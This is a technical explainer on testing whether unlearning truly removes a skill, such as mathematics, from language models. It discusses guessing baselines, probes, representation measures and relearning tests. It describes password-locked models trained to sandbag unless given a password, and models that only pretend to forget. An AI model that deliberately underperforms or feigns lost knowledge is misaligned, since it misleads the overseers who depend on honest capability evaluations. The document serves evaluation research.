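A model that guesses will get about 25 per cent of four-option questions right, and about 20 per cent on MathQA, which has five options. On 400 four-option questions, guessing gives a score between 21 and 29 per cent about 95 times out of 100, so a score of 28 per cent is no evidence of remaining skill. A score of 10 per cent would be more suspicious than 25 per cent. If the model picked an option each time, it could hardly be wrong so often unless it still had some information about which one was right.

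For free answers the floor is close to zero, and a model may well get nothing right at all. If its true success rate is p, the probability of no correct answers in n problems is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence makes that probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1319) ≈ 0.0023

A model that fails all 1,319 GSM8K test problems has a true success rate below about 0.23 per cent. This upper bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of problems. A single correct answer would raise it to 0.36 per cent. If 5 per cent of the problems are faulty and can't register a correct answer, the bound for a score of zero rises only to 0.24 per cent.

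The bound applies to problems like those in GSM8K, with the same prompt and the same way of choosing tokens. It does not cover the bakery problem translated into Hindi or presented as multiple choice with four options. A model with a blocking method such as Key Space Detection could in principle also score zero, although the method leaves all the weights unchanged.

More problems give a tighter bound only if they are really different. Lee and colleagues set aside 500,000 multiplication and division questions for testing, and a score of zero would put the bound at 0.0006 per cent. But the questions use only a few hundred pairs of numbers, so most of them repeat calculations. The same applies to a million problems made from 100 templates.

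### Giving the model many attempts

Most benchmarks use one answer for each problem, often with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token. Users usually get answers with some randomness, and they can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If p is instead 0.23 per cent, the upper bound for a model that failed all of GSM8K, the chance is still about 20 per cent.

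These figures assume that every problem has the same success rate. A model could also average 1 per cent by always solving one problem in a hundred and never solving the rest, and then further attempts would achieve nothing. A developer therefore has to draw many answers to each problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues draw n answers, of which c are correct, and estimate the chance of success in k attempts as

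1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the share of these choices that contain no correct answer. With two correct answers in 200, the estimate for ten attempts is 9.8 per cent.

They applied this to TOFU, the set of questions about invented authors, with 200 answers to each question. The table shows how often at least one answer implied the true one, in per cent:

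| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| RULE, their own method | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting, but the retrained model's result is a reason for caution. That model had never seen the facts, yet its score also rose to 62.2 per cent, presumably because some of 128 plausible guesses will be right. NPO scored 12 points higher, and only that excess suggests hidden knowledge. RULE ended far below the retrained model, so it evidently suppresses lucky guesses as well.

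Guessing is as much of a problem in mathematics. A model that can only narrow the bakery's answer to a whole number between 1 and 100 has a 1 per cent chance of guessing 48 on each attempt, and so the same 63 per cent chance of guessing it at least once in a hundred attempts. The developer can guard against this by using problems with answers in the thousands, checking the working or comparing the result with that of a never-trained model. It also matters whether a user could recognise the right answer among a hundred. This is easy for 3x + 5 = 20, where anyone can check each proposed value of x in the equation, but harder for many word problems.

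The sampling settings also affect the result. Temperature controls how evenly the software spreads its choices over the possible tokens. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total p. On TOFU, top-p mattered more than temperature. When top-p was 0.2, extra attempts revealed almost nothing new even at a high temperature. A test for remaining mathematics should therefore include runs with top-p at 1, which excludes no token.

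### Multiple choice and open answers

Fan and colleagues examined how far the format of a test changes the verdict on their twelve unlearning methods. They removed hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked the WMDP questions both with options and as open questions. The prompt for the open questions included two examples of the short answers they wanted, to prevent failures of format. Another model then judged whether each response implied the correct answer. The table gives the share that did:

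| Approach | Correct open answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70 |
| Making the answer less likely | Gradient difference 3, NPO 2, SimNPO 0, NPO with SAM 0, NPO with IRM 0 |
| Disturbing the representations | RMU 16, RR 18, RMU with latent adversarial training 21, TAR 0 |
| Training the model to decline | IDK+AP 7, DPO 24, ELM 38 |

IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, is meant to make forgetting survive later fine-tuning. RR is related to RMU. The methods in the last row train the model to give replies such as "I don't know" or to answer as a novice would. Two other judges, one of them GPT-4o-mini, produced much the same pattern.

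Some unlearning methods with equal multiple-choice scores differed considerably on open questions. Multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP fell to near chance under both NPO and RMU, but the RMU model still answered about one in six open questions correctly. Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests can overstate how well unlearning has worked and can miss damage to a model's writing.

A low score on open questions isn't enough either. Both models could answer with nonsense, which doesn't show whether the knowledge was gone.

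The result that matters most for mathematics comes from a check on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The forget set was again about biology, and the scores on other tests, in per cent, were:

| Method | MMLU | MathQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 72 | 51 | 0 | 14 |
| RMU | 76 | 53 | 90 | 45 |

NPO reduced the model's GSM8K score to zero even though the forget set contained no mathematics problems. A developer who had used NPO to remove mathematics and tested only GSM8K would have taken a score of zero for complete success. The model's MathQA score was far above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which shows that it could still do some mathematics. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a length limit, suggests that it had lost much of its ability to write a usable answer to anything.

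If mathematics is the target, the developer should look for scores near zero on GSM8K and near 20 per cent on MathQA, with open answers on other subjects close to the original model's. The MathQA score can stay somewhat above 20 per cent because a model that can't solve a problem can still use shortcuts, such as discarding options with implausible numbers.

### A grid of domains

A developer can measure collateral damage by unlearning one domain at a time and testing every resulting model on all the domains. The figures in this example are invented. They give accuracy in per cent, with free answers for mathematics and coding and four options for physics and history:

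| Domain forgotten | Mathematics | Coding | Physics | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 42 | 40 | 69 |
| Coding | 68 | 3 | 63 | 70 |
| Physics | 60 | 57 | 27 | 66 |
| History | 78 | 59 | 62 | 28 |

Each row shows what it cost to remove one domain. Scores on different tests are comparable only after subtracting chance:

share kept = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

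After mathematics is removed, the model's coding score falls from 60 to 42, so it keeps 70 per cent of its coding ability. Its physics score falls from 65 to 40, but guessing would score 25, so it keeps only (40 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 38 per cent, of its score above chance.

Some of that loss is intended, because physics questions that need a calculation belong to the domain the developer wants to remove. Suppose half of the physics questions need a calculation, and the original model scored 65 per cent on both halves. If the unlearned model only guesses on the calculations, it gets 25 per cent of them right, so it must score 55 per cent on the other half to average 40. The ten points it lost on that half are collateral damage. It is simpler to split the physics test into two columns from the start, following the specification.

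Each column shows whether a drop depends on what the model unlearned. In the invented grid, the mathematics score falls to 4 per cent when the model unlearns mathematics but stays at 78 when it unlearns history, so the mathematics examples evidently caused the drop. The Qwen2.5-14B result, by contrast, would appear in such a grid as a zero for GSM8K in the biology row. Random labels would produce whole columns of low scores, because Zhang, Choshen and Andreas found that scores on some tasks fell with almost any forget set.

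The comparison is fair only if all the rows use the same method at a similar level of forgetting. A full grid needs a separate unlearning run for every domain, which takes a lot of compute. The bank can manage with the original model, the model without mathematics and one control that has unlearned an unrelated subject such as history. If the control also fails the bakery problem, the bank should change its method before testing further.

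## Looking for the skill in the model's internal representations

A developer who has the weights can examine the model's internal representations, rather than rely on its answers, to check whether it still works out that 7 times 12 is 84 before writing something else.

### How an answer can change while the computation stays the same

The signal m is strong when "84" is the right answer, and the later weight g adds g · m to the score of "84". For example, when m is 2 and g is 3, "84" has a score of 6. If the only other candidate, "82", has a score of 4, the probability of "84" is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If unlearning then lowers g to 1.5, the score of "84" drops to 3 and its probability to 0.27. The model now usually answers "82", although it computes m exactly as before.

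Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that this gap between output and representation can be as large as one likes. Let R be the model's final vector and S the information it should hide. Moving R along a direction v changes the score of every token. If all the scores change by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Let ε be the largest deviation from such an equal change. Then

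mutual information between S and the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

mutual information between S and R ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where μ is the average position of R along v for each value of S, N(μ) measures how widely those positions spread, and τ² is the variance of the noise along v. The last table of weights determines ε, and the earlier layers determine μ. Training can therefore bring ε to zero, so that the output reveals nothing, and leave all the information in R. The proof assumes normally distributed noise that is independent of S. It shows that unlearning can work this way, but not that any particular method does.

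Some measurements suggest that real methods do something similar. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares each layer's representations of the same text before and after unlearning. The two sets of representations pointed in almost the same direction in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. In those first two-thirds, the change was slightly larger for Chinese than for the other four languages.

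### Training a linear probe

Comparing representations shows how much they changed, but not whether they still contain mathematics. A linear probe tests for this directly. For multiple-choice mathematics, the developer could build one as follows:

1. Pair each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one.
2. Run every pair through the unlearned model and record the vector h at a chosen layer, usually at the last token.
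3. Label the vectors 1 for correct pairs and 0 for wrong ones.
4. Leave the model's weights alone and train only the probe, which computes p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), the estimated probability that the pair is correct.
5. Test the probe on questions that it has not seen.

The probe has one weight in w for each number in h, plus the constant b. If h had only two numbers, (2, −1), with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p would be 0.82, so the probe would classify the answer as correct.

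Zhang, Choshen and Andreas trained such probes on their Llama 2 model before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after training on random labels. They used the fifth-last layer because most layers, except the very early and very late ones, gave similar results. The vectors often had more numbers than there were training examples, which lets a linear probe fit almost any labels, so the researchers penalised large weights in the probes and stopped training them early.

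Forgetting hardly changed the probes' accuracy, even on tasks where the model itself had started to guess. The paper concludes that training on random labels causes shallow forgetting at best.

The MathQA result is weaker evidence of mathematical skill than it seems, because the probe only had to judge an answer already in the text, which is easier than finding one. If the bakery problem comes with the answer 4,800, a model can reject it without doing any multiplication. The paper shows the accuracies only in a graph, and it reports neither a control task nor a comparison with a model that was never trained, both of which such a result needs.

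### Checking that the probe did not learn the task itself

A probe is itself a small model that trains on correct answers, so it may acquire the skill that the developer is looking for. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by memorising. Their real task was to name each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy and call the difference selectivity:

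| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes perform equally well on the real task, but the larger one can memorise almost any labels, so its high score is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Giving it a much smaller hidden layer made it more selective without much loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual precaution, did not reliably help.

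A control task for mathematics could give each number a random label, such as "right" for 48 and "wrong" for 36, and keep the same label in every problem. A probe that learned these labels would only be recognising numbers.

A control probe must be able to use any shortcut available to the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which representations from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Representations from early in the reasoning help more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The experimenters therefore shuffled the labels among representations from the same position and trained control probes on them. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases at the main layers, by an average of 0.28 for a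 Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that selectivity attributes everything learned on the control task to the probe, although the representations may help. Representations carry the identity of each word, which makes word-by-word labels easier to learn. In the paper's experiment, a probe reached 74 per cent on random parts of speech and seemed unselective, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

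The developer can avoid this problem by training the same kind of probe on the unlearned model and the never-trained model, then comparing the probes' accuracy. Suppose the probe is right 83 per cent of the time on the unlearned model. A score of 60 per cent on the never-trained model would mean that the unlearned model has kept a good deal of mathematics, while a score of 81 per cent would mean that nearly all of the result comes from the probe or from general knowledge of numbers.

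The developer also needs to test the probe on pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. Otherwise, the probe could memorise the products in a multiplication table as small as the one Lee and colleagues used.

### Probes that write answers

A linear probe can miss information because it is present in a more complicated form or because the probe's task is too narrow. Earlier researchers used linear probes on RMU that only had to pick an option in a multiple-choice test, and these found little. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead trained a probe at each layer to write out the answer. Each probe starts as a copy of the model's final weight matrix, trains on 80 per cent of the questions in the forget set, and is tested on the remaining 20 per cent.

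The probes generally recovered more than the models' answers contained. For example, one question in a set about news articles was about the year of a stag party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the probe on layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. On hazardous biology, RMU gave the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, 31.2 per cent, but the probes recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the NPO and SimNPO models.

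The main experiments don't include a never-trained model, so it is unclear how much of this the models had kept. On TOFU, for example, each probe trained on roughly 320 answers about the same 20 invented authors who appeared in its test, so it could have learned typical details and guessed from them. The stag party's year is harder to guess, but a single example could still be luck.

They also tried to remove what the probes found, using a method called PARS. It trains the model to forget while a set of probes trains to recover the answers, and rewards the model when the probes do badly. On the news articles, a model trained with PARS resisted relearning better than one trained with NPO and SAM. After relearning, it scored 26.8 for repeating the articles' exact words, compared with 41.3 for the other model. The scores for answering questions about the articles were closer, at 45.3 and 50.1.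 On TOFU, PARS was no better than plain NPO after relearning.

If a model has been trained against a probe, its ability to defeat a similar probe is weak evidence that it has lost the skill. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) uses probes that distinguish a text the model has memorised from a paraphrase with the same length and style. On a small test model, such a probe still scored perfectly after each of five existing unlearning methods. The paper's own method changes only the direction that the probe reads at each layer, so most of the representation can stay as it was. On Mistral-7B, one version of this method reduced even newly trained probes to chance in the middle layers. A developer who uses probes during unlearning should therefore use a different kind of test for the final check.

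### Models that pretend to forget

Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, looked for the forgotten answer without training a probe. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to treat a word as forgotten when a marker in the prompt encloses it. If the marker encloses "Paris", the model should reply "forgot" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. If it encloses "Japan", the model should answer the question as usual. Without fine-tuning, models that were simply instructed to forget the marked word never replied "forgot".

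Takashiro and colleagues examined the models with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's vector into token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. Shortly before the end of the prompt, the lens showed "Paris" in both cases. At the last token, "forgot" became likely only in the final layer. Averages over a set of questions about world facts showed the same pattern. They conclude that the models only pretend to forget.

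The logit lens supports the claim that the models arrive at "forgot" very late, but gives weaker evidence that they carry the answer through the middle layers. Takashiro and colleagues counted the layers in which the right answer was the most probable token. By their definition the count could be as high as the number of layers, but the reported averages ranged from 0 to 0.42. When they tuned only the last layer, the average was zero in seven of eight cases. Tuning the last layer can't erase anything from the earlier ones, so a low count evidently doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone. The logit lens often can't detect an answer before the model has converted it to its final form.

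It is also unsurprising that these models kept the facts, because the same weights had to give the answer whenever the marker enclosed a different word. The experiment shows how a model can withhold an answer on request, but not that methods meant to remove a skill work the same way.

### Measuring how far the representations have moved

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of representations that includes mathematics. It runs the original model and the changed model on the same texts, records the representations at every layer and compares them with four tools.

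PCA similarity uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If c is the first such direction in the original model and c′ is the first in the changed model, the similarity is

cos(c, c′) = c · c′ / (‖c‖ ‖c′‖)

A value near 1 means that the main direction has barely changed, and a value near 0 means that it has turned by about 90 degrees. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a value of −1 may also mean that the direction has not changed, although Xu and colleagues read it as a reversal.

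PCA shift measures how far the average representation has moved. Let a be its movement along the original model's first principal direction and b its movement along the second. The mean PCA distance over L layers is

(1/L) · Σ √(a² + b²)

A layer that moves by 3 in one direction and 4 in the other contributes a distance of 5. A small distance means the layer's representations changed little. What counts as small depends on the model, because some models compute much larger numbers than others.

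Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relationships between texts. For each model, it builds a table K that records how similar the representations of every two texts are, after subtracting the average. It then compares the tables:

CKA = Tr(K K′) / √(Tr(K²) · Tr(K′²))

Tr(K K′) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. CKA normalizes this sum, so it is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. If the bakery problem and a problem about roses were close together in the original model and still are, this raises the CKA even if both have moved.

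Fisher information concerns the weights. For a weight w, it is

F = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)²]

A weight's Fisher information is large if a small change to that weight would strongly affect the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues plot how many weights have each value of Fisher information. If unlearning shifts the whole plot towards zero, the predictions have become less sensitive to the weights.

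### Four kinds of forgetting

Xu and colleagues then fine-tune each unlearned model briefly to see whether its abilities return. They use no more data than the forget set contained, and take it from the forget set, the retain set or unrelated text. This gives four regimes:

| | Other abilities survive | Other abilities collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning restores the target | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
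| Relearning fails | Irreversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

The developer wants the bottom left cell. The table has no exact boundaries between cells, which Xu and colleagues concede are hard to set. "Irreversible" means only that the amount of relearning tried did not restore the skill, which is a weaker claim than saying the skill was removed.

For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5-7B and took the forget set from NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of mathematics problems. They had no well-defined retain set, so they used gradient ascent, NPO and random labels without a retain term. The unlearning came in a series of requests, each with its own batch of problems, and the relearning used all the batches again. The original model scored 80.1 per cent on GSM8K and 9.0 on MATH. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning:

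| Learning rate and requests | Test | Gradient ascent | NPO | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶, 6 requests | GSM8K | 0.0 → 83.2 | 74.1 → 82.6 | 1.5 → 83.3 |
| | MATH | 0.0 → 5.1 | 21.5 → 4.7 | 0.0 → 5.3 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶, 6 requests | GSM8K | 0.0 → 77.8 | 71.8 → 75.7 | 0.0 → 77.2 |
| | MATH | 0.0 → 9.3 | 24.1 → 16.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶, 100 requests | GSM8K | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
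| | MATH | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 6 requests | GSM8K | 0.0 → 1.1 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| | MATH | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

With six requests at the lower learning rates, gradient ascent and random labels reduced the GSM8K score to almost zero, and relearning restored nearly all of it. With more requests or a higher learning rate, the score stayed at or near zero after relearning. In a separate test with one request, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ lowered the score to 30.2 per cent, and relearning raised it to 77.6 per cent.

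The MATH scores are much less reliable. A score of 9 per cent is very low for this model family. NPO was meant to remove mathematics but more than doubled that score, probably by changing how the model presented its answers so that the marking program accepted more of them.

Even the GSM8K results leave two questions open. The relearning data were mathematics problems, which might also have taught a good deal to a model that had never seen any. The published scores for these runs cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the models that failed to recover could still do anything else.

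### Recoverable and permanent collapse

An experiment with another model, Yi-6B, helps with both questions. Here the forget set consisted of abstracts of scientific papers and computer code, and GSM8K measured collateral damage. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent in 100 requests at two learning rates, then relearned on the same kind of text:

| Measure | Original | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
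|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set (%) | 78.9 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 0.0 → 2.1 |
| Accuracy on the retain set (%) | 65.5 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (%) | 73.1 | 19.6 → 70.2 | 19.3 → 19.7 |
| GSM8K (%) | 39.6 | 0.0 → 39.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Mean PCA distance, forget set | 0 | 11.5 → 1.4 | 133.2 → 104.6 |

At the lower rate, the GSM8K score fell to zero and then recovered completely after relearning on abstracts and code rather than mathematics problems. The model could hardly have learned to solve word problems from that data in so short a time, so the skill must have survived. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can score zero when a skill is only suppressed.

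At the higher rate, the model lost all its other abilities along with mathematics and recovered none of them. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, stayed at the level of guessing. The Qwen models that failed to recover may also have lost their abilities in general, not just mathematics.

The two collapsed models had almost the same benchmark scores, but their representations differed greatly before relearning. The mean PCA distance was more than ten times larger at the higher rate. CKA stayed high in the recoverable model. In the other model, it fell close to zero in most layers, and the Fisher information shifted permanently towards zero.

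Relearning may have caused some of the permanent damage. In a shorter run with six requests, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, gradient ascent with a retain term left the GSM8K score at 37.8 per cent, and relearning then lowered it to 7.3. After NPO, relearning lowered the score from 24.7 to 2.0. If relearning used the same high learning rate as unlearning, it could have harmed the models by itself, and a lower rate might have restored more of the skill.

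The type of data used for relearning also matters. After gradient ascent at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on the forget set was zero, and paraphrased questions, jailbreaks, worked examples and storing the weights at lower precision never raised it above 0.03 per cent. Relearning on a tenth of the forget set raised it to 67.3 per cent. The same amount of retain data had no effect, but when the amount matched the whole forget set, retain data raised accuracy to 75.9 per cent and unrelated text raised it to 65.7 per cent.

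### The case that seemed to last

Only one method came close to lasting, targeted forgetting. It combines gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Xu and colleagues tested it on three models, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Model and relearning data | Forget set: original, unlearned, relearned | Retain set: original, unlearned, relearned |
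|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, half of the retain set | 78.9, 37.8, 46.9 | 65.5, 55.9, 58.3 |
| Yi-6B, unrelated text | 78.9, 27.8, 31.5 | 65.5, 51.4, 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, unrelated text | 78.3, 48.5, 53.2 | 63.0, 56.5, 59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, unrelated text | 76.4, 42.6, 49.8 | 63.5, 53.5, 56.2 |

Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is necessary because they didn't retrain the models on any of the forget set in these tests, and in their main experiments retraining on a tenth of it was enough to restore performance. The forgetting was also incomplete, and the models lost 4 to 12 points on the retain set even after relearning.

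The first row is particularly weak evidence because even plain gradient ascent, which nobody considers lasting, reached only 45.2 per cent after relearning on retain text equal to 60 per cent of the forget set. The second row is stronger evidence, since relearning on unrelated text restored much more after plain gradient ascent. None of the four tests involved mathematics.

### What similar and different representations prove

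Xu and colleagues argue that, with a fixed amount and type of relearning data, the mean PCA distance predicts whether a model will recover. This prediction worked well for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, but it didn't hold across methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gradient ascent moved that model's representations by 1.79 and cut accuracy on the forget set to 0.1 per cent, and relearning restored it to 73.2 per cent. NPO at a higher rate moved them less, by 1.26, but accuracy recovered only to 43.6 per cent.

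A large distance doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either. In Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent produced a distance of 40.4, yet relearning brought accuracy on the forget set back to 77.0 per cent. If unlearning only applied the same rotation to every vector in a layer, PCA similarity might fall to zero, but CKA would still be exactly 1, and a single weight matrix could reverse the rotation.

A high similarity does not prove that the skill is intact either. PCA similarity uses only one direction out of thousands, and CKA is dominated by large differences between texts, such as their language or topic. The signal that separates 84 from 82 may be tiny by comparison, and a method could erase it without visibly changing either measure. Xu and colleagues observe that in mathematics, small changes in the representations can accompany large differences in performance.

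A model can also contain information in a form it no longer uses. One test is to copy a representation into another model and see whether that model can use it. *TULIP* (2026) did this with a model that had learned a set of facts and another that had never trained on them. Given a single representation from the first model, the second produced the right token for every fact in the forget set, so its later layers could read out answers they had never learned.

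For mathematics, the developer could copy representations from the unlearned model into the original one. If the original model then completes the calculation, the unlearned model has kept that part of the skill in a usable form. A representation from the token just before the final answer to the bakery problem may contain only the number 48, perhaps copied from the written solution. One from before "7 − 3 = 4" can show whether the unlearned model still represents which step comes first. If the original model doesn't complete the calculation, the skill may be gone, or the unlearned model may store it in a form that the original model's later layers cannot use.

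## Relearning tests and other ways to draw the skill out

A probe can miss a skill that the model stores in an unexpected form. Relearning tests avoid this problem: the developer briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model on mathematics and measures how quickly the skill returns. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which looks for traces of a forgotten language in speech models, uses the term "savings on relearning" for a model's head start in relearning what it has forgotten.

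### Comparing two learning curves

A head start shows up only next to a model that doesn't have one, so the test needs a never-trained model as well:

1. Choose the training problems, the number of steps and a list of learning rates before seeing any results. Set aside other problems for testing.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model once at each learning rate and test it at regular intervals.
3. At each interval, keep the highest accuracy that any learning rate has produced.
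4. Repeat all of this with the never-trained model and plot both curves.

Lee and colleagues used this protocol in their arithmetic experiment. They kept only the highest score across learning rates, because a badly chosen learning rate can produce a low score even if the model still has the skill. For example, if an unlearned model scores 12, 56 and 31 per cent at three learning rates after 100 steps, the curve should show 56 per cent.

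In the following invented example, the original model solved 80 per cent of the test problems. The table gives the strongest recovery in per cent:

| Steps | Unlearned model | Never-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 25 | 20 | 2 |
| 50 | 44 | 5 |
| 100 | 56 | 13 |
| 200 | 70 | 30 |
| 400 | 76 | 55 |
| 800 | 78 | 70 |

The unlearned model passes 50 per cent somewhere between 50 and 100 steps. A straight line between the two measurements, the method used in *Lost but not erased*, puts the crossing at

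50 + 50 × (50 − 44)/(56 − 44) = 75 steps

The same calculation for the never-trained model gives 200 + 200 × (50 − 30)/(55 − 30) = 360 steps. The ratio is 360/75, or 4.8, so the unlearned model needs about a fifth as many steps. If unlearning had removed the skill, the ratio would be close to 1.

The choice of 50 per cent is arbitrary. In this example the ratio is 5.6 at 30 per cent accuracy and 4.0 at 70 per cent, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve. Shilov and colleagues found that their masked model was worse at biology than the strictly filtered one for the first 150 steps of relearning, although both needed the same number of steps in total. Step counts are also hard to compare between experiments, because the amount of text in a step can vary widely. Each step in their experiment contained 260,000 tokens of biology.

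### How the comparison can mislead

A relearning test needs to treat the unlearned model and the retrained comparison model identically. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models that store facts as a network of linked entities, tests 48 relearning configurations and uses the same data and settings for both models in each. It repeats every configuration with three random seeds and records the peak of each run.

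A relearning test may also be too weak to restore anything. *Distance Is Not Enough* tried several optimisers on the TOFU authors. With stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of them, none of the unlearned models recovered, but the comparison model didn't learn anything either. Someone who had run only this test on an unlearned model might have concluded that the model was safe. With Adafactor, all the models lost their general abilities.

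The developer can guard against this by running the test on a model known to still have the skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by fine-tuning them to solve problems properly only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For the MATH problems, they trained DeepSeek-7B-Math to imitate Pythia-1B when the password was missing. If a relearning test can't restore mathematics in a locked model like this, its failure to restore it in an unlearned model is little evidence that the skill is gone.

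A model can also appear to have lost a skill because it is damaged more generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran relearning tests for hazardous biology and cyber security on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The versions made with RMU and its adaptive variant regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Some other versions regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. A developer should therefore repeat the retain tests before and during relearning. Shilov and colleagues went further by comparing their masked model with filtered models stopped early in training, when their general performance was as poor as the masked model's.

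It is also a mistake to compare two methods by how many points each model regains. A model that goes from 20 to 60 per cent accuracy regains fewer points than one that goes from 2 to 56, but ends up better at mathematics. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* avoids this problem by saving many versions of each model during unlearning and comparing pairs that had nearly the same accuracy before relearning.

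### Testing facts with other facts

Retraining a model on forgotten material can teach it that material again, so recovery alone doesn't show that the model still held it. In 2024, Deeb and Roger avoided this problem for facts. They had a model unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Because the facts give no clue to one another, any improvement on those left out of the retraining has to come from facts that the model still held.

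Each of their datasets had five parts with 157 questions each. They retrained on four parts and tested on the fifth, trying six learning rates and keeping the best result. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the test did not depend on the wording used for unlearning. They summarise the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

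For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent under gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. These figures are for unlearning that reduced the model's retain accuracy by at most 5 per cent. Recovery often remained high even when unlearning was allowed to badly damage the model's other abilities, so the need to protect those abilities does not explain why the facts remained.

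The formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70 per cent, an unlearned model that only guesses among four options has a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36 per cent, which is far below 88 per cent.

Facts learned in fine-tuning were harder to recover. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for invented people and then made it unlearn them. For gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent, so accuracy was at most ten points above guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. Tests on invented facts, such as those about TOFU's fictional authors, may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is.

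The researchers also checked that their test could detect facts that had been hidden individually. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the facts were still in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83 per cent.

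At least one later paper, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), reports a contrary result. It retrained a model on two of five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. In the same paper, NPO with SAM did much worse. Relearning on unrelated facts and retain data raised one measure of the forgotten knowledge from 15 to 58 per cent. The first result is encouraging but doesn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts may leave the others hidden.

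### Why skills need the never-trained model

Mathematics problems can't be separated in this way. A model trained on 628 word problems will get better at other word problems, whether or not it ever had the skill before. Deeb and Roger checked that this didn't happen with their birth years. A model that had never seen any of them reached only 31 per cent on V after training on T, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They acknowledge that their test doesn't cover capabilities such as coding.

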